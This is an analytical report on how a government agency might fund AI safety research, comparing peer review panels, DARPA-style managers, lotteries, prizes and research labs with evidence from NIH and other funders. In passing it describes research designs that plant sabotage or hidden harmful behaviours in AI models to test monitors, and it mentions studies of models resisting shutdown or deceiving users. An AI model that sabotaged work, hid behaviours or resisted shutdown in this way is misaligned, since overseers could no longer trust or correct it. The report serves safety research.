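The NIH recently stopped scoring the investigator, and its reviewers now seem to give more weight to the importance of the research. These changes may have made its scores less reliable. Forscher and colleagues had found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, probably because papers and past grants are easy to count. They agreed much less about the significance of the research, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. The changes could still be an improvement, since reviewers can agree about a famous investigator and all be wrong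 about the project.

Training reviewers probably wouldn't solve the problem of disagreement between them. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders, where average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from the stable habits of particular reviewers. Most of it was specific to the application or unexplained. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help a little.

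### New ideas and familiar ones

Critics also accuse panels of preferring safe projects. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers about 15 of the 150 short proposals on endocrine disease, and hid the names of applicants and reviewers from each other. To measure novelty, they counted how many pairs of each proposal's standard keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

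Boudreau and colleagues found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored worse. This finding is less certain than the study's random assignment suggests, because novelty itself can't be assigned at random. The penalty was close to zero before they adjusted for the topic, the applicant's record and other features of the proposal, and large afterwards. The most novel proposals may also have been less promising. Li and Agha's results are evidence against a strong bias towards low-risk research, since good scores predicted the most cited papers especially well, though again only among grants that the NIH had funded.

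The random assignment does support Boudreau and colleagues' other finding, that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of the flaws.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examined whether NIH applicants benefit when reviewers have cited their work in the previous five years. Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. According to a draft of the paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%. At the NIH's current success rate, that would be an increase from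 13% to 13.4%.

Differences between the two studies might explain why their results conflict. The medical school's reviewers scored anonymous proposals alone. NIH reviewers know who the applicant is and argue in front of colleagues, so a reviewer who wants more money for a field can speak up for it.

Related reviewers were also better at recognising good work. To check this, Li had to measure the quality of rejected applications too, so she looked for papers the applicants published on the same topic soon after the review. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. In the published paper she concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The NIH would gain little by insisting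 on reviewers with no stake in the field.

### Scoring AI safety proposals

All this evidence on accuracy relies on papers, citations and patents. Erosheva and colleagues note that there is no accepted gold standard for judging grant review even in established fields, and AI safety offers less evidence to judge by. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has been cited a huge number of times, partly because it made chatbots better products. A funder that judged its panels by citations would therefore reward them for backing capabilities research. It would also undervalue a team that discovered how AI could help terrorists and sensibly kept the details private.

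A safety funder could use narrower measures, which take months rather than the decade or more that citations need. For example, it could plant sabotage in an AI agent's work to see whether a monitoring method catches it, or ask a second team to repeat a test to see whether the results match. These measures show whether a project met its aims, but not whether it was worth doing.

Experts disagree sharply about which dangers from AI matter most. Some think the main danger is that AI systems will escape human control, while others regard this as a distraction from fraud, cyberattacks or surveillance. Cancer researchers on a review panel may disagree about which treatments will work, but they all agree that cancer is deadly.

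Averaging scores handles this kind of disagreement badly. Suppose a panel of 20 considers a proposal to test whether AI models resist being shut down. Ten members think the danger is serious and give the proposal a 1, the best score. The other ten think the danger is fanciful and give it a 7, so the average is 4. A modest proposal to make chatbots refuse harmful requests more consistently gets a 3 from everyone, so it ranks higher. Under the NIH's cap on overall scores, the sceptics could not have rewarded the first proposal for excellent methods.

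An agency could decide in advance how much to spend on each danger from AI, then set up a separate panel for each and ask reviewers mainly about the methods. The reviewers would probably agree more, but only because the agency had already settled the hardest question, which is how to divide the money among the dangers.

The field's small size also limits peer review. Forscher and colleagues recommend 12 reviewers per application, which would mean 9,600 reviews for the Alignment Project's 800 applications, and many of the people qualified to review are applicants themselves. The agency could look outside the field for reviewers, as it will have to for applicants. But if Boudreau and colleagues are right about novelty, an economist or physicist who applies with ideas unfamiliar to AI safety may start at a disadvantage, although the Alignment Project did fund several such people.

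### Reviewers with ties to AI companies

Many of the best-qualified reviewers have worked for a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), receive its money or computing credits, or hope for a job there. The company money that worried Acemoglu could also influence which safety projects a panel likes. A reviewer who owns shares in a developer might mark down a proposed test that could delay its next product, or favour research the company would otherwise have to fund.

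Conflict-of-interest checks usually cover links between the reviewer and the applicant. In AI safety, a reviewer may have never met the university team applying but have ties to the company whose model the team wants to test. An AI safety agency would have to ask reviewers about shares, consulting fees, recent employment and job offers, and compare their answers with the models and companies each proposal could affect.

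Li's 3% is a poor guide to how much would be lost by excluding these people, because she studied scholarly links between biologists, not financial ones, and the loss depends on who is left to review. Industry hires most new American AI PhDs, so a strict rule could remove most of the people who have worked on the largest models. Many of the remaining reviewers depend on a few philanthropies, which have their own views about which risks are important.

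As a compromise, company scientists could answer factual questions in writing but take no part in scoring. The agency could ask them, for example, whether a method would work on a large model or whether their employer already uses it. The answer to the second question would also help the agency judge whether the work would happen without its funding, although a company might have reasons to give a misleading answer.

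Public funding in other fields gives some reason to worry that panels favour applicants they know. Hu and Huang (2022) found in *Connections and Scientific Grants* that Chinese researchers with a connection to a panel member were more likely to win a grant from the country's main science foundation. Some of that advantage could come from panel members knowing more about the applicants they are connected to, as at the NIH.

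### What a two-year wait costs

An NIH applicant who has to resubmit can easily wait two years for the project to start. In most of biology this is frustrating, but the research question will normally still be relevant. AI models change much faster, so a question about them may be out of date by the time the project starts.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a 100-fold increase over two years. If the trend continued, models that could manage 27-hour tasks when a scientist applied for a grant would manage 2,700-hour tasks, well over a year of full-time work,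 when the money arrived two years later.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 197 days for its whole record. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become at each rate.

| Doubling time | Six-month wait | One-year wait | Two-year wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
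| 131 days | 3 times | 7 times | 48 times |
| 197 days | 2 times | 4 times | 13 times |

Halving a two-year wait would therefore make a large difference at any of these rates. None of the rates means that models become 100 or even 13 times more useful or dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they exaggerate progress on messier work. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that the company's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

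Some research would be out of date before it began. A study of whether a particular chatbot helps novices grow a pathogen would examine a product that few people still used. A test built from the hardest tasks that today's models can manage would be so easy for new models that it could not distinguish between them. A fix for one model's tendency to deceive users might be unnecessary or ineffective in its successor.

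Other projects would still be valid, but AI might already have done them. A mathematical proof about an algorithm's safety stays true. But models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where they can check their answers, so a model might find the proof while the application is in review. A model might also write the testing software that another applicant has proposed.

Research that depends on judgement should stay useful for longer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A good experimental design can also stay useful after the model it was written for has been replaced. The pathogen study needs volunteers, a comparison group, a secure laboratory and a way to score the results, all of which would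 work with a newer chatbot. The economists in the Alignment Project are applying to AI the theory of how to get honest answers from someone who knows more than you do, and that theory does not depend on how long a task the AI can finish. Doctoral training also keeps its value if the student learns more than how to use this year's tools.

Interpretability research is harder to classify. A description of one model's internal parts loses much of its value when people stop using that model, but the method used to produce it may work on the next model if the design is similar.

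An agency could use these differences by reviewing urgent tests of current models within weeks and keeping full panels for slower work. It should also let applicants name the question and the method but choose the model when the money arrives. Even with faster review, recipients need permission to change their plans along the way, because a five-year grant lasts much longer than the wait for it.

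### Applications and reviews written by AI

AI has also made it much easier to write an application. The NIH announced in July 2025 that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each scientist. Some scientists had been submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI, and one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency also said that an application substantially developed by AI would not count as the applicant's original idea. It still allows limited help from AI, such as with editing.

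The cap stops the worst abuse but not a general increase in applications. Few scientists submitted more than six a year, but if thousands submit two instead of one, the panels have far more to read and everyone's odds get worse. The rule on originality is hard to enforce because an edited AI draft looks much like a human one. It would also suit AI safety research poorly, since researchers increasingly use AI agents to suggest and run experiments. An agency could reasonably ask applicants to explain their plans in a short interview, as AI Forge does with its pitch day.

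AI could also help review proposals, but in 2023 the NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, because uploading a proposal can breach confidentiality. The danger is greater in AI safety, where a proposal might describe how to expose flaws in a company's model, and a reviewer might paste it into that company's chatbot. An agency could avoid this by running a model on its own computers.

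The trials so far support using AI as an assistant more than as a judge. In 2025, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, gave randomly chosen reviewers AI feedback on their drafts, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. These were reviews of finished papers, which are easier to assess than plans. In one of METR's tests, which was closer to a reviewer's job, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

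An AI reviewer could read every application and would probably give similar scores each time it read the same one. This would make the scores more reliable but not necessarily more accurate. A model's odd preferences would affect every application, whereas a human reviewer's affect only a handful, and applicants would soon learn to write for the model. Old NIH proposals are also a flawed test of AI reviewers, because the models may have been trained on papers that came out of the successful ones.

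### The case for panels

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* reports that the NIH supported most of the landmark studies that led to Nobel prizes, and funded more than half of the studies that biomedical patents cite. Defenders of peer review can cite this record, which is good evidence that the money was useful but weaker evidence that the panels chose well, since any sensible method of spending so much on able scientists would have produced many discoveries.

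Panels can also agree more than the NIH studies suggest. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the reviewers of a large European research programme, even before they discussed the applications. Some disagreement is useful because, as Hesselberg and colleagues point out, reviewers who always agree may be too alike to notice what the others miss. A proposal to test an AI model's knowledge of pathogens needs a biologist to check the laboratory work and a computer scientist to check the test, and there is no reason to expect them to give it the same score.

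Another argument for panels is that they make favouritism harder. An NIH study section can have more than 30 members, who discuss applications with an official present and then vote in secret. A reviewer who wants to help a friend has to persuade many of the others. Li's figures suggest that some bias survives this process, but that it is small. A programme manager who chooses alone may have better judgement than a panel, but a company that wanted to influence the agency would only have to win over that one person.

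Panels also leave a record. Rejected applicants usually receive written critiques, which they can use to improve the proposal or to show that a reviewer misunderstood it. Congress can ask why an award went ahead against the panel's advice. An AI safety agency's findings could cost AI companies a great deal of money, so the agency would benefit from being able to show that independent scientists had supported a project, even if their scores were only moderately accurate.

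Nobody has properly tested whether these benefits justify the months and the work. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes the latest Cochrane review, a systematic survey of the research, as finding "little empirical evidence" on the effects of grant peer review. The existing evidence suggests that an AI safety agency could trust panels to reject weak proposals, but should not use a small difference in scores to choose between two good ones.

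## Ways to choose projects without panels

A funder can leave the choice of projects to one official, to the scientists themselves, to chance, or to a contest that pays whoever reaches a goal. Most of these methods still use expert reviewers at some stage but rarely need a vote on which of two good proposals is better.

### DARPA's programme managers

DARPA usually hires a programme manager from a university, company or government laboratory for three to five years. The manager picks a technical goal that nobody has reached and must persuade the agency's leaders to fund it. The leaders use a list of questions that a former director, George Heilmeier, drew up in the 1970s, such as what people do today, why a new approach might succeed, what it will cost and how to check progress halfway. DARPA then publishes a call for proposals. Experts assess the proposals, and the manager recommends several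 teams, which often try different routes to the same goal.

Suppose the goal is software that catches an AI agent sabotaging the code it writes. The manager could give teams two years to build a monitor that finds 95% of planted sabotage, with false alarms on no more than 1% of honest work. Four teams might start, and after a year the manager could drop the two weakest and give their money to the others. An NIH study section scores each proposal separately and has no such control afterwards.

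The successes that DARPA's supporters cite, such as the early internet, can't show that managers choose better than panels would. The closest evidence comes from ARPA-E, an energy agency built on the same model. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study by Goldstein and Kearney which found that ARPA-E's programme directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or described as creative. These choices did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance. Nobody yet knows whether they led to better results in the long run.

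In the last section, half the panel loved the proposal on AI shutdown and half thought it fanciful. A programme manager with this freedom could fund it without persuading the sceptics.

The method suits a defined engineering goal, such as the sabotage monitor. It suits theory less well, because a milestone set for the second year may no longer make sense by then. A line of research can also lose its supporter when a manager leaves. ARIA's bet on mathematical proofs shows how much can depend on one director's judgement.

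### Long-term funding for people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private philanthropy, pays biologists to pursue whatever research they think best. They stay at their universities but become the institute's employees. In the 1990s, the institute appointed them for five years at a time and was fairly lenient at the first renewal. Those who lost their appointment received two more years of support while they found other funding.

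*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career awards who mostly relied on NIH grants. The study gave more weight to the award winners whose earlier careers most resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists, then compared how the two groups' work changed.

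The Howard Hughes scientists published about 39% more papers than expected, and almost twice as many in the most cited 1%. They moved into new topics more often. They also published about a third more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which suggests they took more risks.

Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work. But the institute did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have picked people who were about to do their best work anyway. It also gave them more money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of patience.

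In AI safety, this kind of funding best suits open-ended theory. A mathematician studying when an AI system's behaviour in training predicts its behaviour afterwards may need three years to find the right way to state the problem, but to apply for an R01 she would have to submit a research plan at the start.

The agency would have trouble choosing people, because few researchers have a long record in AI safety. If it chose only the best known, it would support ideas that are already popular. It could also recruit some researchers from economics, mathematics and computer security, as the Alignment Project has done. It would need a limit that the Howard Hughes institute doesn't, because a safety researcher with complete freedom could switch to capabilities research. Researchers could be allowed to change projects as long as the new one was still about safety.

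### Lotteries above a quality bar

In most funding lotteries, reviewers decide which applications are good enough, and the money goes to a random selection of those. Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed this method in *Research Funding* because panels can't reliably rank the best applications.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery since 2022 to award grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and about 60% pass and enter the lottery. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards, and 19% of applications succeeded. If the usual share passed the quality check, each application in the lottery had about a one-in-three chance.

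The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the pool of applicants grew by about 70% after the lottery began. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so the lottery may have changed who applied more than who won. Reviewing the extra applications also takes up some of the time the lottery was meant to save.

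*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) explains why a lottery might save applicants time when a funder cuts the number of awards. In an ordinary competition, applicants face stiffer competition and keep polishing their proposals. In a lottery, they compete only for a ticket, which is worth less when there are fewer awards, so they put less work into their proposals.

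Two funders have some evidence on results. One of them, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, let a jury pick some projects and drew others at random from a pool the jury thought worth funding. The two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers, according to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025). That is the foundation's own assessment, and it could easily have missed a moderate difference because the scheme made only 183 grants in total.

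New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applications since 2013, so the losers are a good comparison group for the winners. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The study is too small to be conclusive, since its results are consistent with winners publishing anywhere from a third fewer papers than losers to 39% more. It also tests only whether the money helped, not whether a panel would have chosen better.

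The strongest evidence against lotteries comes from AI research. Wang studied 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine learning conference, to see which would have been best to accept if there had been a few more places. The papers with the highest average review scores later earned more citations than a random draw would have. A lottery would probably do less harm to a funder's choices, because the funder would draw only from applications that had passed a quality test, whereas Wang's draw included every eligible rejected paper.

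Wang also tested the idea behind a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. The NSF has proposed trials of golden tickets. When extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted that year, papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random. Papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations. However, Wang inferred enthusiasm from the scores, and a reviewer with only one ticket might choose more carefully.

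### Better lotteries, and other ways to save time

Lotteries are meant to keep tiny differences in score from deciding which applications get funded, but a quality bar can bring that problem back. If all applications above the bar have an equal chance, scoring slightly higher can take an application from no chance to one in three. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) tested lotteries that also fund the best applications automatically, and found that a one-point change in a single review could shift an application's chance of funding by more than 30 percentage points.

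Their solution is to let the chance rise steadily with the score:

chance = w × q + b

Here q is the proposal's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets how quickly the chance rises with q. The funder adjusts b until the chances add up to the number of awards, treating any result below 0 as 0 and any above 1 as 1. Suppose four proposals score 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and there is money for two. With w at 2 and b at −0.6, their chances are 0, 20%, 80% and 100%. This method also reduces another fault of the simple lottery, which can fund a proposal and reject one that is clearly better, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out.

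Some funders hold a lottery before peer review. In 2024, a German foundation for innovation in higher education received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500 and invited only those applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 projects. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that application, review and administration cost €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone interested had sent a full proposal.

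A safety agency could save a lot of work this way, but it would reject more than 90% of ideas before anyone had judged them. That seems a poor trade-off in a field where reviewers can at least recognise weak proposals. The German study also gives no evidence of how the projects turned out.

Having applicants review each other's proposals, known as distributed peer review, could be more useful. In a British trial, it made decisions 53% to 65% faster than usual, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience* (2025). Reliability rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. The method suits AI safety because the field has few qualified reviewers who aren't also applicants. The agency would have to stop applicants from marking down their rivals, for example by giving them proposals from a different competition.

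The UK Metascience Unit ran simulations and trials of lotteries and concluded that the evidence was too weak to call them highly effective. A small lottery still makes sense for early theoretical ideas, where $100,000 buys a few months' work and experts can't tell which ideas will prove useful. It makes much less sense for a $20 million experiment, because the agency should debate at length whether such an experiment is worth doing.

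### Prizes

On 13 March 2004, DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, offering $1 million to the fastest team to finish within ten hours. Nobody won. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won. Google later hired leading members of both teams to build its self-driving cars.

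DARPA's driverless-car race worked well because anyone could see who had won, and the agency did not have to guess in advance which approach was best. In 2004 it did not have to pay the prize. The teams still had to spend money and months of work, which puts researchers without a rich sponsor at a disadvantage. The race is also an odd model for Acemoglu's pro-worker AI, because driverless cars can put taxi drivers out of work.

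The proposed AI Grand Challenges Act, which its sponsors reintroduced after the 2024 version failed, would have the NSF run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million each, and at least $10 million for a breakthrough in cancer. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* reports that most of the subjects are uses of AI in fields such as health and energy, but that the bill also covers problems with AI itself, including explainability. One sponsor, Senator Martin Heinrich, presents the prizes as a counterweight to private investment in tools that "automate away good-paying jobs". The money would come from other agencies, companies, non-profits, and state and local governments, so an AI company could fund a prize on the safety of its own kind of product.

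For AI safety, prizes suit engineering goals that a judge can check. An agency could train 100 models, hide a harmful behaviour in half of them and pay the team that best identifies the altered models. Similarly, the organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, planted flaws in widely used software, and the winning team received $4 million for an AI system that found and repaired them.

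Planted flaws may differ from real ones, though. A team could win by learning how the organisers hide flaws, and its method might then miss a flaw that a model picked up by accident. The agency could make this harder by having a separate group train the final set of models with unannounced methods. A prize for "an AI that never deceives people" would be much worse, because no test could show that someone had won it.

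### Independent research teams

Some safety research needs engineers more than it needs professors. For instance, a shared library of tests for AI agents needs people to write the software, fix it and update it for each new model. Universities struggle to keep such staff when each grant funds a single project.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed paying for whole organisations instead. In IFP's plan, the government would fund 25 "X-Labs" at $10 million to $50 million a year each for seven years, or between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year in all. They would receive block grants, which let an organisation decide for itself how to spend the money. The plan has four kinds of award:

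- one for institutions that do open-ended basic science;
- one for teams that build a missing tool or dataset;
- one for organisations that hand out small grants themselves;
- and a starter grant of $1 million to $3 million for groups that are still forming.

No more than 70% of the labs could renew, so at least eight of the 25 would lose their funding after seven years. That would make room for newcomers, but it could close a good lab simply because most of the others were good too.

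IFP co-founder Caleb Watney argues in rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* that it may be easier to recognise a strong organisation than to predict which project will succeed. He compares the agency to an investor judged on a whole portfolio. His main evidence is a set of successes, including AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes. But AlphaFold came from a Google company, and he does not count independent institutes that spent as much and found little.

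The NSF adopted the name and part of the idea in May 2026, when it announced $1.5 billion over ten years for its own X-Labs. A team first gets up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months of preparation. If it passes a review, it can receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years, with a possible renewal. Spent evenly, the $1.5 billion would come to $150 million a year, enough to fund three teams at the highest rate.

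The NSF pays most of the money only when a team reaches agreed milestones, so these aren't block grants in IFP's sense. But it gives teams unusual freedom in other ways. Under the NSF's original call, a team had to control its own hiring, budget and inventions, and be able to make decisions "in days not weeks". Applicants send eight pages, and the best give a presentation. Outside experts review them individually, NSF staff rank them, and an official makes the final choice.

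An AI safety team would struggle to qualify for NSF's call, because none of the five listed topics is AI safety and projects that mainly build testbeds or data centres are excluded. The call also excludes technologies that already attract substantial private investment, which might rule out work on commercial AI models. A safety agency could copy the structure without these exclusions. It should also set milestones that teams can meet by completing a test, whatever the result.

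It is too early to say whether the programme works, because the first teams were due to start this month. In the summer the NSF had still not written the criteria for choosing which teams would get the large awards, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. The White House wants to cut the NSF's spending on basic AI research by 32%, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘*. If that happened, a few large teams might replace many small grants instead of adding to them.

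### One government project instead

All these methods spread money among separate groups. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argues for something closer to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Under this plan, the government would make the leading AI companies work together on safety. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and train the riskiest models only in secure government data centres, cut off from the internet. Outside scientists would get access to large models there.

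The case rests partly on speed and partly on experiments that nobody else will do. FAI wants researchers to deliberately train some models to behave badly, and to build others that are too expensive to be profitable, to reveal dangerous abilities years before companies sell models that have them. Companies have little reason to pay for this work, and the average NIH grant of $675,000 wouldn't cover it.

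FAI's plan would also speed up capabilities research, because the project would build the most powerful models in the world. FAI accepts this risk because it thinks a secure laboratory is the best place to discover a dangerous system. In 2023, FAI thought a budget of several billion dollars would put the government ahead of the companies, but the largest technology companies now each spend tens of billions a year, mostly on data centres.

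Defenders of grants reply that nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, so one organisation shouldn't choose all the approaches. Suppose there are ten approaches, and each has a 10% chance of success with the whole budget and a 6% chance with a tenth of it. If the approaches fail for unrelated reasons, funding all ten gives a 46% chance that at least one succeeds. But if a tenth of the budget cuts each approach's chance to 0.5%, because the experiments need enormous models, funding all ten gives only a 5% chance.

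Whether an agency should split its money among separate grants or fund one central project depends on the type of research. Theory and small tests lose little when the money is split, while the largest experiments may be worthless at a tenth of the size. A central project can keep some variety, as the Manhattan Project did by trying several ways of making bomb fuel at once. It would still be vulnerable to its leaders' mistakes about which approaches to keep. Separate grants can also lack variety if every panel likes the same ideas.

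FAI's project would legally require the companies to cooperate, but a government could pass that law and still fund many independent groups. FAI itself suggests funding some of the research through DARPA-style projects, competitions and independent teams.

### A mixed design

An agency with $300 million a year, close to the most the field could absorb at first, might divide it like this. The sums are illustrative, since the evidence isn't good enough to set exact amounts.

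| Method | Type of problem | Yearly budget | What it could pay for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programme managers | Defined engineering goals | $70 million | Five programmes, such as the sabotage monitor |
| Review panels | Careful studies that stay relevant for years | $60 million | About 90 grants of the NIH's average size |
| Independent teams | Shared tools | $60 million | Three teams of engineers and scientists |
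| Long-term funding for people | Open-ended theory | $50 million | 100 researchers at $500,000 each |
| Central project | Large experiments | $40 million | Computing and staff for one or two experiments at a time |
| Lottery | Early, cheap ideas | $10 million | 100 grants of $100,000 |
| Prizes | Goals that a judge can check | $10 million | One or two contests, with some money to help poorer teams enter |

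The $40 million would not pay for training a model as large as the companies' best. The central project would have to work on smaller models or negotiate access to existing ones. Anything larger would need a special appropriation.

Different people should run the different parts, so that a proposal one of them dislikes can still be funded by another. They would also need to pass work to one another. If a theorist with long-term funding found a promising way to detect deception, a programme manager could pay three teams to turn it into software, and an independent team could maintain the version that worked best. Running all seven methods would take a lot of staff, so an agency with $100 million could start with programme managers, small grants and long-term funding for people, and have the NSF or DARPA run any prizes.

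The agency could use its lottery to find out whether its small grants make a difference. It would ask all entrants to agree to a follow-up, then check after two years what the winners and losers had produced. With 100 winners a year, it would have more people to compare after one round than the New Zealand study had in total.

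## Whether grants change what scientists study

A scientist who wins a grant may do much the same research she would have done without it. If so, the agency has gained little, however good her proposal was. A funder that wants more AI safety research, or more of the worker-friendly AI that Acemoglu described, needs scientists to move into the subject and stay there. The best evidence on whether funding leads scientists to change subjects comes from the NIH.

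### The price of a new subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the NIH's targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. Each call he studied set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers they issue such calls mainly to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Congress also asks for particular topics, but staff tend to broaden its requests. After the Zika outbreak, for example, Congress requested research on the virus, and the call that covered a Zika vaccine also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

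Myers measured how similar each funding call was to a scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that compares two documents and gives extra weight to rare topics they share. He then looked at which scientists applied to which calls. If scientists apply to calls far from their earlier work only when those calls offer much more money, the extra money indicates how much they need to be offered to change topics. His model also accounts for competition, because a large sum is less attractive when many others will apply for it.

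Whether scientists applied for a grant depended much more on how close their work was to the call for applications than on the money offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for closeness had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers estimated that expected funding has to quadruple to make a scientist's next project one standard deviation less similar to her past work, which is a small change in topic. For example, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might naturally try a dengue vaccine next. A more typical next project would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. She would need four times the expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue vaccine, even though both projects involve vaccinating monkeys against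 a virus.

A draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) put the difference at an extra $1 million a year, which implies a rise from about $330,000 a year to $1.33 million. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) also estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change her research by 30%, much more than any common NIH grant pays.

The agency still gets some benefit from the extra money, since the scientist spends it on research. Myers found that targeted grants may even be good value, because more productive scientists apply for them. But Sampat notes in *Taking Stock*, a review of research on NIH funding, that this advantage disappears once Myers accounts for differences between scientists and fields. The grants seem to have attracted better scientists without making anyone more productive.

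AI researchers might change topics for less money than biologists would. A piece of biology equipment often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for a different kind of experiment, whereas a computer scientist can use the same rented chips to study deception or translation. But she may also have a company job offer that no university grant can match. Myers's estimate also comes from scientists who had already specialised. Doctoral students have less to give up, so fellowships for them may be a cheaper but slower way to change a field's direction.

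### What happens when the money ends

Myers also compared applicants for targeted NIH grants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because some parts of the NIH had more money to spend that year. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had requested. Both effects faded after four to five years.

British scientists behaved similarly. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions*, studied 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Scientists with grants on themes the funder chose changed their subjects more than comparable scientists with grants for their own ideas, but both groups tended to move back toward their earlier subjects after their grants ended.

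Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, followed scientists who applied to targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than similar scientists who had not applied, but rejected applicants moved about as far as those who won grants.

This has at least three possible explanations. Writing the application may have given people ideas that they pursued with other money, in which case the call worked and the grant mattered less. The applicants may already have been moving towards the topic, in which case neither the call nor the grant changed much. Or the foundation may have chosen a topic that other funders were also starting to support. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated the effect of the scheme from the effect of who applies to it.

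The NIH and Swedish results differ on whether winning a grant changes what scientists study, perhaps because unsuccessful applicants in Sweden found it easier to fund the same topic elsewhere. Neither result supports a short programme. An AI safety agency that paid for three-year projects and then closed could expect many of the scientists it funded to return to their old subjects.

### Applicants just above and below the funding line

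In a 2011 study of R01 applications from 1980 to 2000, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren estimated how much a grant adds to a scientist's output. NIH institutes mostly funded applications in order of score, so a scientist who narrowly missed a grant was usually about as good as one who narrowly won.

Jacob and Lefgren found that winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that unsuccessful applicants got money from somewhere else.

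As a rough calculation, suppose the grant paid for a quarter of a winning laboratory's work and papers rose in line with spending. If losers found no other money, winners would publish a third more than losers. A gap of only 7% means that losers did about 93% as much work as winners, instead of 75%, so other sources would have replaced about three-quarters of the grant. The quarter is an assumption, and the replaced share would be lower if extra money produces fewer papers than the money before it.

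The NIH's total effect was probably larger than these figures indicate. When a biologist rejected by the NIH wins money from a cancer charity, the charity can't give that money to someone else. If the NIH funds the biologist, the charity can fund another scientist instead. Comparing NIH winners and losers leaves out that second scientist's benefit.

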